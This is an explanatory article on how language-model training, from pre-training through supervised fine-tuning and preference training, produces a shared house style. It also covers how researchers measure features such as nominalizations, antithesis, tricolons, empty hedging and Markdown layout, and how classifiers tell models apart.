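# Why Post-Trained Language Models Write in a Recognizable Persuasive Style

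## How a language model is trained and how writing style is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a sequence. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Different companies build them, yet many readers find their prose similarly polished, confident and full of contrasts. The *house style* of these models is the set of patterns in wording, grammar, rhetoric and formatting that are more common in their text than in comparable human text. A *tell* is a single feature that is much more common in model text than in comparable human text.

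Researchers study where the house style comes from, given that models start by learning from human writing, and what it shows about the preferences that developers reward in training. They also study how the style affects people who read a claim or an argument written in it, and whether it reliably identifies a text as the work of a model. Answering any of these questions takes some knowledge of how developers train a model and how researchers measure a style.

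### Pre-training and the base model

Training starts with a very large collection of text. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) lists the usual sources: web pages archived by the nonprofit Common Crawl, computer code, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia. Most of the text comes from the web. In Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI released in full, Common Crawl supplies 85.3% of about three trillion tokens. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a whole word or a piece of one. A typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

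During pre-training, the model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token a little more probable. Developers clean the raw web text beforehand, but nobody grades the remaining sentences, so graceful and clumsy ones count the same. The result is a *base model*, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant.

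*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers turn language models into chatbots, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, supplied the name George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law, the rights of plant breeders and the place of the year 2009 in the calendar. The passage reads like scraps of web pages run together, which is roughly the material the model had learned to continue. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made by training Llama 3.1 further, replied "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models produced the right name, but only Tülu 3 had gone through *post-training*, all the training after pre-training that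 turns a base model into an assistant.

### Example answers and preference pairs

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. As Lambert explains, the model still does next-token prediction, but the data now consist of prompts with answers, and special markers separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Developers also leave the prompt out of the score, so the model practises writing only the answers. For the prompt about 2006, the example might be the two-sentence reply above, and training would make each of its tokens more probable. The model therefore learns to imitate whoever wrote the example, including their choice of words. People wrote most of the examples in early projects, but today a stronger model often writes them, so one model's phrasing can pass into another.

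An example answer shows the model one acceptable response, but not what a worse one would look like. *Preference data* show which of two responses a rater prefers. Suppose that the model, after SFT, answers the same prompt twice, once with just "George W. Bush" and once with the full sentence including the dates. A rater compares the replies and marks one as better. Since both are correct, the choice can only be about the amount of detail and the wording.

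Raters often record their preference between two responses on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while an early project at Anthropic used eight points, which rules out ties. Before training, developers commonly reduce each judgement to a chosen and a rejected response, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

Developers hire professional annotators through data companies to rate answers and give them long written instructions, or they show ordinary users two answers and record which one they click. They also use language models as raters. For UltraFeedback, an influential preference dataset, a model scored several answers to each prompt, and developers then paired the best-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. Lambert cautions that the chosen response in any such pair was preferred to the alternative but may still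 be wrong. He also notes that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Outsiders can seldom inspect the judgements that shaped a given chatbot.

### Reward models and preference training

Raters cannot judge every response a model might produce, so developers train a second model to score responses in their place. This *reward model* is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model, altered to output a single number instead of text. Training on the pairs pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. Only the difference between the two scores matters. After training, the reward model can score any new response to any prompt. Its score covers the whole response, so it doesn't show how much comes from being correct and how much from being well written.

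In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the model being trained then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point helps prevent training from finding responses that score well but that people would not want. A simpler method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Preference training* refers to both methods.

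Lambert prints a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's answers to the question of what RLHF is, first after SFT alone and then after DPO. The SFT answer was four paragraphs of ordinary prose. The DPO answer had similar content but was longer, and it used numbered points with bold labels, followed by lists of applications and challenges. One prompt cannot establish a general pattern, but this example shows that a model's style can change while the content stays largely the same.

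### Tasks with checkable answers

Some tasks don't need a rater. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code to see whether it passes its tests. In reinforcement learning on such tasks, the model receives a reward when its answer passes the check. If developers treated the question about 2006 this way, the program could check only for the name "George W. Bush", and the wording of the explanation would not directly affect the reward.

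Models trained heavily on checkable tasks can still go through preference training. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained its R1 model, known for step-by-step reasoning, at length on checkable problems. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of them general queries, and finished with a round of training that used both checkable problems and reward models for general preferences.

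Two well-documented projects, InstructGPT and Tülu 3, show how the balance of training ingredients has shifted. InstructGPT was the OpenAI model whose method the first ChatGPT largely followed. The figures come from Lambert, who helped build Tülu 3.

| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 10,000 examples, mainly by people | About 1 million examples, mainly by models |
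| Preference data | Comparisons on 33,000 prompts | About 1 million pairs |
| Preference training | RLHF on 31,000 prompts | DPO |
| Checkable tasks | None | About 10,000 prompts |

Newer training recipes are harder to lay out in a table because several developers now train a set of specialist models, in coding or mathematics for instance, and then train one final model to match all their outputs. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots do not publish their full procedures, so finding out which stage introduced a writing habit mainly requires open models, whose versions before and after a given stage can be compared.

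### Counting features

A program can measure style by counting specific features, such as contrasts of the form "not X but Y". Longer texts contain more of everything, so researchers report rates per 1,000 words or per 1,000 tokens. A 300-word answer with three such contrasts has 10 per 1,000 words, while a 2,000-word essay with six has 3. Dividing by length does not correct every measure. The ratio of different words to total words falls as a text gets longer, because writers repeat themselves more. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026), which compares student reports from before and after the arrival of chatbots, leaves out this ratio because it depends so strongly on length.

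Many studies measure style using a list of 67 features, nearly all grammatical, that the linguist Douglas Biber used in a 1988 book to compare 23 kinds of speech and writing. A program labels each word with its part of speech and then searches for the features. One is the *nominalization*, a noun made from a verb or an adjective, such as "development" or "robustness". Another is the present participial clause, which appears twice in a sentence by OpenAI's GPT-4o quoted in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024): "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The list also includes contractions, first-person pronouns, passives without a stated agent, and softening words such as "barely" or "nearly".

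Biber found that these features rise and fall together, and he grouped them into dimensions. One dimension contrasts involved language, which often uses contractions and "you", with informational language, which has many nouns, prepositions and long words. Another, which he named "overt expression of persuasion", includes infinitives, conditional clauses and words such as "must" and "will".

That second dimension measures only part of what people mean by persuasive writing. Biber's list does not include *antithesis*, the rejection of one alternative to affirm another, or the *tricolon*, a series of three parallel words, phrases or clauses. A program using the list would count the "not" in "not a setback but a lesson" as an ordinary negation. It would also miss headings and bullet points. Researchers who study rhetoric and formatting need separate counting rules, which are newer and less settled.

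### Comparing like with like

How often a model uses a feature is evidence of a house style only when compared with a human rate, and the choice of human text can change the result because people adapt their language to the situation. "Sometimes we're formal or informal", Alex Reinhart told Johndrow in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article. Linguists use the word *register* for the kind of writing or speech that a situation calls for, such as news, oratory or informal answers.

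Suppose that people and a model both use 40 nominalizations per 1,000 words in academic prose and 10 in conversation. If the model's sample is four-fifths academic prose and one-fifth conversation, and the human sample is the reverse, the model's overall rate is 34 and the human rate is 16. The model then seems to use nominalizations about twice as often as people do, even though the rates are identical in each register. Averaging across registers can also hide a real difference, because a model that is too formal in conversation and too casual in academic prose can match the human average exactly.

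*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) shows the second problem in practice. Its simple classifiers used Biber's features to separate human from model text. A classifier trained on five registers together was right 88.1% of the time, while classifiers trained on one register each were right 92.0% to 98.8% of the time, because pooling the registers blurred differences between human and model text that were clear within each one.

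Topic matters as well, since an article about a trial needs different words from one about a football match. Researchers commonly hold topic and register steady in two ways. Reinhart and colleagues took 12,000 human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They asked models to continue the first passage for 500 words in the same style, then compared the output with the second passage. Base models can be tested this way because they are trained to continue text.

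Nieth and colleagues object that a continuation prompt already contains the human style, so the model only has to continue it. They instead gave the model a description of what to write. For news, it received a one-sentence summary of a BBC report and an instruction to write the start of the article; for fiction, it received the same story idea that a member of an online forum had answered. Both human and model texts stopped at around 400 tokens, and every human text dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so none contained its output. This method is closer to how people use chatbots, but it excludes base models because they tend not to follow instructions. The continuation test is therefore better for studying what post-training changed, while prompting with a description is better for studying how a chatbot writes without a human text to imitate.

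Human writers also differ from one another, so some gap between any two sets of texts is normal. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) scales the gap between model and human passages by how much two consecutive human passages usually differ. Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate sets of 600 human texts, measured the distance between them across all 67 features, and checked whether the model's texts lay further from human writing than that. Their distance measure adds the average similarity among the human texts to the average similarity among the model texts, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. It captures differences in how much texts vary and how features combine, as well as differences in averages. A model that matched the human average for every feature in every text would still register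 as different, because human writers vary.

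## What the style consists of

A user who asks a chatbot to argue that the town library should open on Sundays might receive something like this invented paragraph:

> Opening the library on Sundays is not simply a scheduling decision. It is an investment in our community. A library is a place of learning, connection and opportunity, offering residents of every background the space to grow. The question of funding is undeniably complex and nuanced. Yet the expansion of access remains essential, ensuring that every family can thrive.

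It contains most of the features that researchers have counted in model prose:

| Words in the paragraph | Feature |
|---|---|
| "not simply a scheduling decision. It is an investment" | Antithesis, against a view nobody had put forward |
| "learning, connection and opportunity" | Tricolon |
| "offering residents...", "ensuring that..." | Present participial clauses |
| "investment", "connection", "expansion" | Nominalizations |
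| "undeniably complex and nuanced" | A hedge that names no source of doubt |

The paragraph leaves out the cost of Sunday opening and the number of people who can't come on weekdays, and changing two or three words would turn it into an argument for a swimming pool. It exaggerates the style, since these features are much less concentrated in real output. Their frequency varies by feature, and the gap between models and people is widest for single words.

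### Words

In the 500-word continuations that Reinhart and colleagues collected, GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, "tapestry" at 155 times and "intricate" at 119 times. A word can have a high ratio and still be rare if people hardly use it, but "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts and "amidst" in 27%. The post-trained version of Llama 3 70B used "unease" at 63 times the human rate and "palpable" at 47 times. These words are unremarkable in a novel, but the models also used them in genres where people seldom do, such as news and academic prose.

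Lists of telltale words and phrases go out of date quickly because the tells change from one generation of models to the next. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human web articles with articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the best-known tells, such as "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than the human writers, but it had around 3,700 other tells. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, still has 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that appear at least twice as often as in human articles.

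Models' preference for long words has lasted better. All seven models that Nieth and colleagues tested used longer words than people did, in every register. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, words of more than seven letters made up 25.6% of the model's persuasive messages and 21.5% of the human ones. *The Economist*, quoted in Gruber (2026), asked four chatbots to write versions of its articles from summaries and found more Latinate suffixes in the results. Many of these suffixes, such as "-tion" and "-ment", turn verbs into nouns, so the preference for long words is partly a grammatical habit of using nouns formed from verbs.

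### Grammar

The standard measurement of that grammar comes from Reinhart and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2025. Their main comparison uses 8,290 human texts of six kinds, including blogs and television scripts, for which all six models produced a usable continuation. The post-trained models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate and nominalizations at one and a half to two times. GPT-4o slightly exceeded both ranges, at 5.3 and 2.1 times. It also used "that" clauses as subjects ("That the plan failed surprised nobody") 2.6 times as often as people did, and joined phrases with "and" 1.9 times as often. The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to the human rates.

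The post-trained Llama 3 70B combines these habits in one sentence when it recommends schemes to "reduce deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution, while also promoting sustainable consumption patterns". "Deforestation", "destruction", "pollution" and "consumption" are nominalizations, the three problems form a tricolon, and a participial clause adds a further benefit at the end. Linguists call such prose informationally dense because it packs many nouns into each clause, but a dense sentence can still tell the reader little. The participial clause is especially convenient for a writer with little to report, because it attaches a result to a sentence without explaining how the result comes about, as "ensuring that every family can thrive" does in the library example.

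The style also differs from bureaucratic prose. Both use many nouns, but bureaucratic prose is also known for passives that leave out who did something. GPT-4o used these about half as often as people did.

These features are regular enough for a program to recognize. A classifier given only how often Biber's features appear in a text picked the right source out of seven (people and six models) 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two versions of the same model, but it also attributed 9.8% of the human texts to a model.

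GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and in that experiment each had a human passage to imitate. Nieth and colleagues tested seven open models without such a passage on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, fiction and news. Every model used more participial clauses and more nominalizations than people did in every register, except for the two Qwen models in fiction. The models also put more adjectives before nouns and used the past tense less, with a few exceptions in fiction.

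Other differences appeared in only one register. In conversation, all the models overused prepositions before relative pronouns, as in "the friend to whom I spoke", which few people say aloud. The models also differed most from people overall in conversation. Showing a model up to three human examples sometimes reduced the difference, but in every register, every model still differed from people more than two sets of human texts normally differ from each other. The models also tended to vary less from one text to the next than people did, except in conversation, where they varied more. This evenness may be part of what readers recognize.

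### Antithesis

Biber's features do not cover antithesis, so for *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) wrote a separate program to find it. Epanorthosis is the Greek name for a figure of speech in which speakers correct what they have just said. The program looks for "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the same kind of contrast split over two sentences, as in the library paragraph. Boggia ran it on human texts in seven genres and on short texts that three sizes of Anthropic's Claude wrote from prompts that named the genre but never mentioned the figure.

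People use antithesis about fourteen times as often in argumentative essays as in encyclopedia articles, so a single overall ratio would be hard to interpret. Boggia divides the model's rate in each genre by the human rate in the same genre and calls the result the Epanorthosis Index. An index of 1 means the model uses antithesis as often as people do in that genre. The p-value estimates how often a gap at least as large would appear if someone shuffled the human and model labels at random.

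| Genre | Human rate per 10,000 words | Claude rate per 10,000 words | Index | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

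Claude models used antithesis at about twice the human rate in speeches and a fifth of the human rate in informal answers. Boggia reads this as a failure to adjust to the situation, with the models overusing antithesis before an audience and underusing it where a knowledgeable peer would qualify a claim. The two larger models caused the excess in speeches, with 37 and 46 uses per 10,000 words, while the smallest model matched the human rate.

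The results only weakly support that reading. With seven tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce at least one apparent finding about 30% of the time. A simple correction for the number of tests lowers the threshold to 0.007, and Boggia acknowledges that neither result passes it. The oratory comparison uses only 19 passages of human speech and 17 by Claude. The human speakers include Jefferson, Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt, so the comparison mixes differences between people and models with differences between centuries. The essay comparison has the same problem because its human author is John Stuart Mill.

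The program also makes mistakes. When Boggia checked an Italian version by hand, 82% of its hits in model text were real, but only 17% in human text, where "not" and "but" often occur together for ordinary reasons. If the English version erred at the same rates, human informal answers would contain about 1.4 real cases per 10,000 words and Claude's about 1.1, so the shortage would almost disappear. The excess in oratory would grow to about eleven times the human rate. The Italian error rates may not carry over to English, but they suggest that the shortage in informal answers is a less reliable result than the excess in oratory.

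The phrase "rather than" is much easier to count, because nearly every occurrence marks a real contrast. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues searched for it in research papers on natural language processing, the field that studies language models (*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, 2026). Its rate rose from 0.134 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.993 in 2026. Over the same years "instead of" became less common, so the rise isn't simply due to researchers comparing more things.

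Nobody knows how much of any 2026 paper a model wrote, so Zamaraeva and colleagues also had models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 papers published in 2019. "Rather than" appeared 0.11 times per 1,000 words in the original papers, 0.08 in GPT-4o's, 1.62 in GPT-5.6 Sol's and 1.98 in GPT-6 Sol's. Three recent Claude models used it in nearly every paper, but at lower rates than the two newer GPT models. Heavy use of this phrase therefore seems to be newer than the participial clauses, which GPT-4o already used.

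In Druck's web articles, GPT-6 Astra used a wider group of contrasts, including "rather than" and "not just", at about 12 times the human rate. This is compatible with the near-human rates that Boggia found for Claude in journalism, because the models differ and Boggia's program does not count "rather than".

### Tricolons, questions and hedges in argument

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, measured a wider range of devices in 225 argumentative essays, split equally into three groups. Experts wrote the first group for outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and non-experts wrote the second, mostly for Medium and *Real Life Magazine*. Both groups predate ChatGPT. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the third group in answer to questions on the experts' topics.

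A language model then annotated every text using Bakhshi's taxonomy, which has three levels. The first level has ten rhetorical devices, including the tricolon, the rhetorical question, the aphorism and the explicit self-correction.

The second level is stance, the way a text signals how sure its writer is. Bakhshi separates two kinds of marker that a simple count of hedges would treat as the same. A genuine marker ties a claim to evidence or to a degree of likelihood, as in "judging by the biopsy results" or "probably". Performed hesitancy, Bakhshi's term for markers that only sound careful, includes phrases such as "deeply nuanced" and remarks such as "it depends on how one defines causation" when no definition follows. The third level describes how the whole argument ends.

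| Average per text, unless stated | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricolons | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |
| Self-corrections | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Performed hedges per 100 sentences | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Genuine markers per 100 sentences | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |

The models used nearly twice as many tricolons per essay as the experts, but about 1.7 times as many per sentence, because their essays were longer (105 sentences against 93). Even so, a tricolon appeared in model text only about once in 15 sentences. The models asked fewer than half as many rhetorical questions. Of the other eight devices, only self-correction differed significantly, and it was rarer in model text. This is compatible with the findings on antithesis, because Bakhshi counts self-correction only where a writer visibly revises a phrase, as in "or rather",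 which excludes the "not X but Y" form.

So the models use more of some kinds of rhetoric but not others. Bakhshi suggests this is because a tricolon can go almost anywhere, while a rhetorical question needs a point in the argument where the reader already shares the answer. This is plausible, but the counts alone can't confirm it.

Hedges follow a similar pattern. Models used performed hedges at twice the rate of either human group, but they used genuine markers at a rate between those of the experts and the non-experts. Their essays therefore contained a normal amount of real qualification plus extra empty qualification.

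Bakhshi combines the two levels in a score called form-meaning divergence, which is meant to show how far a text's rhetorical intensity exceeds the evidence it offers:

divergence = (devices per sentence × performed hedges per sentence) ÷ (genuine markers per sentence + 1)

An essay of 100 sentences with 20 devices, 10 performed hedges and 25 genuine markers scores 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.016. The models averaged 0.017, the non-experts 0.012 and the experts 0.009. The models' scores differed significantly from those of both human groups.

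The score is a poor measure of what it is named after. Because the formula multiplies devices by performed hedges, a text without such hedges scores zero however extravagant it is. Bakhshi's own example of overclaiming, a sentence that begins "Without question" and calls the effects of lost sleep "nothing short of profound", would score zero. Genuine markers also have little effect, since doubling them in the 100-sentence essay lowers its score by only a sixth. The formula doesn't account for whether any claim is true. It detects florid prose and empty caution in the same text, which the models did produce more often.

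Another measure is how evenly a writer spreads the devices. Bakhshi divides each text into 50-word stretches, finds the share of the text's devices in each stretch, and calculates the entropy of those shares, scaled so that 1 means a perfectly even spread. The models scored 0.753, against 0.666 for the experts and 0.697 for the non-experts. Bakhshi takes this to mean that people save their devices for the points in an argument where they are needed. But some of the gap may exist only because a text with more devices can fill more stretches. In a text of 50 stretches, the highest possible score is 0.59 with ten devices and 0.77 with twenty.

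The prompt complicates all of these comparisons. It told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human authors wrote for magazines and websites without those instructions. Bakhshi thinks the request for honesty reduced the empty hedging, which would make the true gap larger. But the request could just as well have caused some of that hedging, because a model told to discuss uncertainty has to express some. It may also have encouraged the models to leave the question open at the end, which they did in 24% of their essays, compared with 2.7% for the experts.

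The tricolon result is more reliable because the prompt included no request for triples. It still depends on automatic labels that Bakhshi did not formally check against human annotators' labels.

### Punctuation and layout

The em dash, for years the best-known sign of the style, is no longer a reliable one. Druck found that GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, while Claude Opus 5 used them at near the human rate. Franzen reports that Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, uses almost none.

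In *The Economist*'s comparison of 1.2 million words, as quoted by Gruber, chatbots used less punctuation overall than human writers, with fewer commas and semicolons and hardly any parentheses. One reason was that they wrote longer sentences, with "and" as their most overused word. Another was that they did not quote experts. The policy messages mentioned earlier showed no significant difference in sentence length, so long sentences may be particular to journalism or to the models *The Economist* tested.

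Layout is the most visible part of the style in a chat window. Models produce headings, bullet points and bold type by writing Markdown, a notation that uses ordinary symbols to mark formatting. They often do this unprompted, even in answers to casual questions. *The Last Fingerprint (2026)* proposes that both layout and punctuation reflect a general tendency to structure text, which persists in the em dash when a user forbids headings and bullets. Any such explanation now has to account for why the em dash has become rare in several recent models.

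Layout strongly affects whether two answers look alike to a reader. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to compare pairs of answers by form alone. Of 25 automatic measures, the use of lists correlated most strongly with those judgements, at 0.59, compared with 0.41 for length.

Qiu and colleagues removed any instructions about style or format from a set of open-ended questions, then asked 18 models to answer them. On a scale where 0 means identical use, two answers from the same model differed by 0.07 in their use of lists, and answers from two different models differed by 0.16. For headings, the differences were 0.08 within a model and 0.40 between models. Models therefore differ much more in their use of headings than in their use of lists.

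### Devices of advocacy without an occasion

This style isn't especially persuasive by one established measure, Biber's dimension of overt persuasion. Nieth and colleagues found that human how-to articles and fiction tended to score higher on it than the models' versions. In the how-to articles, people pressed the reader to act more than the models did.

The house style is also persuasive in the sense that it uses an advocate's devices. Antithesis supports a claim by rejecting an opposing one. A tricolon makes a list feel complete, and a show of caution makes the writer seem fair. Each has a proper use in a speech or a closing argument. Readers notice chatbots using the same devices in a product description or a reply about software, where there is no opponent and nothing to win. These devices may or may not change anyone's mind, but it is possible to test whether the text needed them.

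Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, ran that test on the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". They collected 5,285 answers from five commercial models and found that the construction appeared 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as in human texts. They then sorted each use by what the context required.

Their example is the sentence "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O", which means that a computer's storage, not its processor, is making it slow. If the user has just said that a faster processor didn't help, the contrast answers a real question. If nobody has mentioned the processor, it rejects an idea that nobody was considering. If the answer has already ruled out the processor, the contrast repeats that point, though the sentence is equally true in all three situations.

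Peng and colleagues classed only 1.3% of 307 uses by models as wrong or misleading, and 52.8% as correct but unnecessary, compared with 33.3% of human uses. The largest difference was in contrasts with an idea that nothing in the context had raised, which made up 24.1% of the models' uses and 12.1% of the human ones.

The human figures are rough because they come from just 33 examples, written in answer to different prompts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled the models' uses, and the researchers then audited the labels. Even so, the result describes the style more clearly than frequency alone. Perhaps a third of the contrasts people write are unneeded. The share is larger for models, which also use the construction several times as often, so readers see far more unneeded contrasts in model writing.

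Zamaraeva and colleagues had two experienced researchers mark each "rather than" that annoyed them in passages from English research papers, without knowing where the passages came from. They marked about one in ten of the uses from 2026 and almost none from 2019, though they seldom agreed on which ones. The marked uses presented the rejected option less favourably than the other uses did, and coders more often judged it to be a straw man, a position that no competent researcher would defend. Their examples of a favourable option contrasted with an unfavourable one include "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". No researcher sets out to find artifacts, which are false patterns produced by the method, so the phrase makes a finding sound better without adding evidence.

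## How far different models share one style

People who say that chatbots all write alike may mean any of three things. Suppose ten residents each ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a letter in favour of opening the library on Sundays. All three chatbots may differ from human writing in the same way, for instance by using more nominalizations. Letters from different chatbots may also closely resemble one another. And each chatbot may give all ten residents nearly the same letter. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, each chatbot may keep repeating its own letter even if the three chatbots' letters are very different.

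There is good evidence that models' writing differs from people's in a common direction and that each model repeats itself. Models are more alike in their ideas than in their wording, so whether they resemble one another depends on which is compared.

### A shared direction away from human writing

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models from different companies revise the same 300 human-written personal narratives and tracked 13 features of style, such as contractions. When simply asked for a better version, every model changed every feature significantly, and each feature moved in the same direction in all three models. The rewrites had fewer contractions, less first-person language, a more varied vocabulary and more elaborate punctuation. The 13 features came from earlier research on style, so a different list might have shown less agreement.

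*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with human text on 24 features. All 13 began sentences with "However" more often than people did, by an average of 332%, and 12 of them used more numbered lists. But a single model can distort an average. Headings increased by an average of 16,853%, but OLMo-Instruct's increase was 209,675%, so the other twelve must have averaged roughly 800%.

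Whether models punctuate more or less than people can also depend on the human text in the comparison. The same 13 models used far fewer em dashes and semicolons than people on average, and the four chatbots in The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) punctuated less than journalists. But the personal narratives became more heavily punctuated when models rewrote them. Edited journalism has plenty of punctuation and personal stories may have little, so models could be punctuating both at the same level, somewhere in between.

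Models do not share every well-known habit. In The Economist's test, only Claude used more em dashes than human writers. ChatGPT and Claude used "not X but Y", "not only but also" and groups of three more often than Gemini, Grok or the human writers did. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) concludes that there is no single "AI language", because each model differs from human writing in its own way, both overall and in particular genres. In the *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, even models from one company usually did not group together. Models differ from human writing most consistently in their long words and noun-heavy grammar, which Nieth and colleagues found in nearly every model and register they tested, and much less consistently in punctuation and rhetorical devices.

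### Telling models apart

Models' writing differs enough that a classifier can usually identify which one produced a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. For four small open models, the figure was 96.3%.

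Some chatbots write longer answers or use more bold type, which might explain how a classifier can tell them apart. To test this, Sun and colleagues changed the prompts or altered the responses, and measured how well the classifier could still identify which chatbot wrote each response.

| Change | Five chatbots | Four open models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Prompt asks for one paragraph of at most 100 words | Not tested | 93.0% |
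| Prompt asks for plain text without formatting | Not tested | 91.4% |
| Program removes punctuation and formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| Program also shuffles the words | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Another model paraphrases the response | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Another model translates it into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Another model summarizes it in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Program keeps only the formatting | 73.1% | 77.7% |
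| Random guessing | 20% | 25% |

Formatting alone reveals a lot about which model wrote a response, but the classifier is almost as accurate without it. Word choice reveals more, since accuracy stays near 89% even when the words are in random order. Accuracy also stays above 90% after paraphrasing, which changes many of those words. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the models also differ in meaning. But a paraphrase can keep a response's length, order of points and level of detail, and any of these could also identify the model. A one-paragraph summary removes much of that information, and accuracy falls to 58%, which is still well above chance.

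High accuracy shows that a difference is reliable, but the difference can be tiny. If two chatbots wrote the same essay word for word, except that one always began with "Certainly", a classifier could separate them perfectly. Openings also reveal a lot about which real chatbot wrote a response. Classifiers that saw only the first token were right about half the time. GPT-4o often began with "Certainly" or "Below is", while Claude tended to refer back to the prompt with phrases such as "According to the text".

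Sun and colleagues also used the classifier to find which models were most alike. They added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five chatbots, left one model out of training at a time, and had the classifier assign its responses to one of the others. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT, and often assigned Claude's and Gemini's to ChatGPT too. The classifier could only assign responses to a model it was trained on, so the result shows which of those models Grok most resembles, but not how closely. Models within one family were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

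### Tells that belong to one family

The chatbots in that experiment date from 2024 or early 2025. Druck's study for Graphite shows which expressions distinguish newer ones. Nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families wrote 90,000 articles on the same topics as 10,000 human articles, all of which predate ChatGPT. According to Franzen, every model received the same fixed prompt, which did not ask it to imitate a person or avoid known signs of AI writing.

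The researchers then searched for single words, phrases of two or three words, and patterns with gaps, such as "less like a ... and more like". They counted an expression as a tell if it passed a minimum frequency and a model used it at least twice as often as people did, after adjusting for the amount of text. *'This Matters': Researchers Identify Thousands of New Tells in AI Writing* (Dellinger, 2026) advises some skepticism about the findings because Graphite is a marketing company. But Graphite has published both the articles and the tells, so other researchers can repeat the counts.

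The search found nearly 13,000 tells, and 65% of them were unique to one family. The newest model from each family in the original study had a distinct set of habits:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical expressions | "rather than", "not simply" | "single most" | "furthermore" |
| A heavily used device, relative to people | Corrective framing, 12 times | "Less X, more Y", 82 times | Intensifiers such as "highly", 13 times |
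| Em dashes | 88% below the human rate | Near the human rate | Far below the human rate |
| Mannered prose, relative to people | 1.2 times | About 2.5 times | About 2.5 times |

"Mannered prose" is Anthropic's term for using metaphor and flourish instead of direct statement. Claude Opus 5 scored the articles on 1,000 of the topics for mannered prose, so that row depends on the subjective judgment of one of the models being compared.

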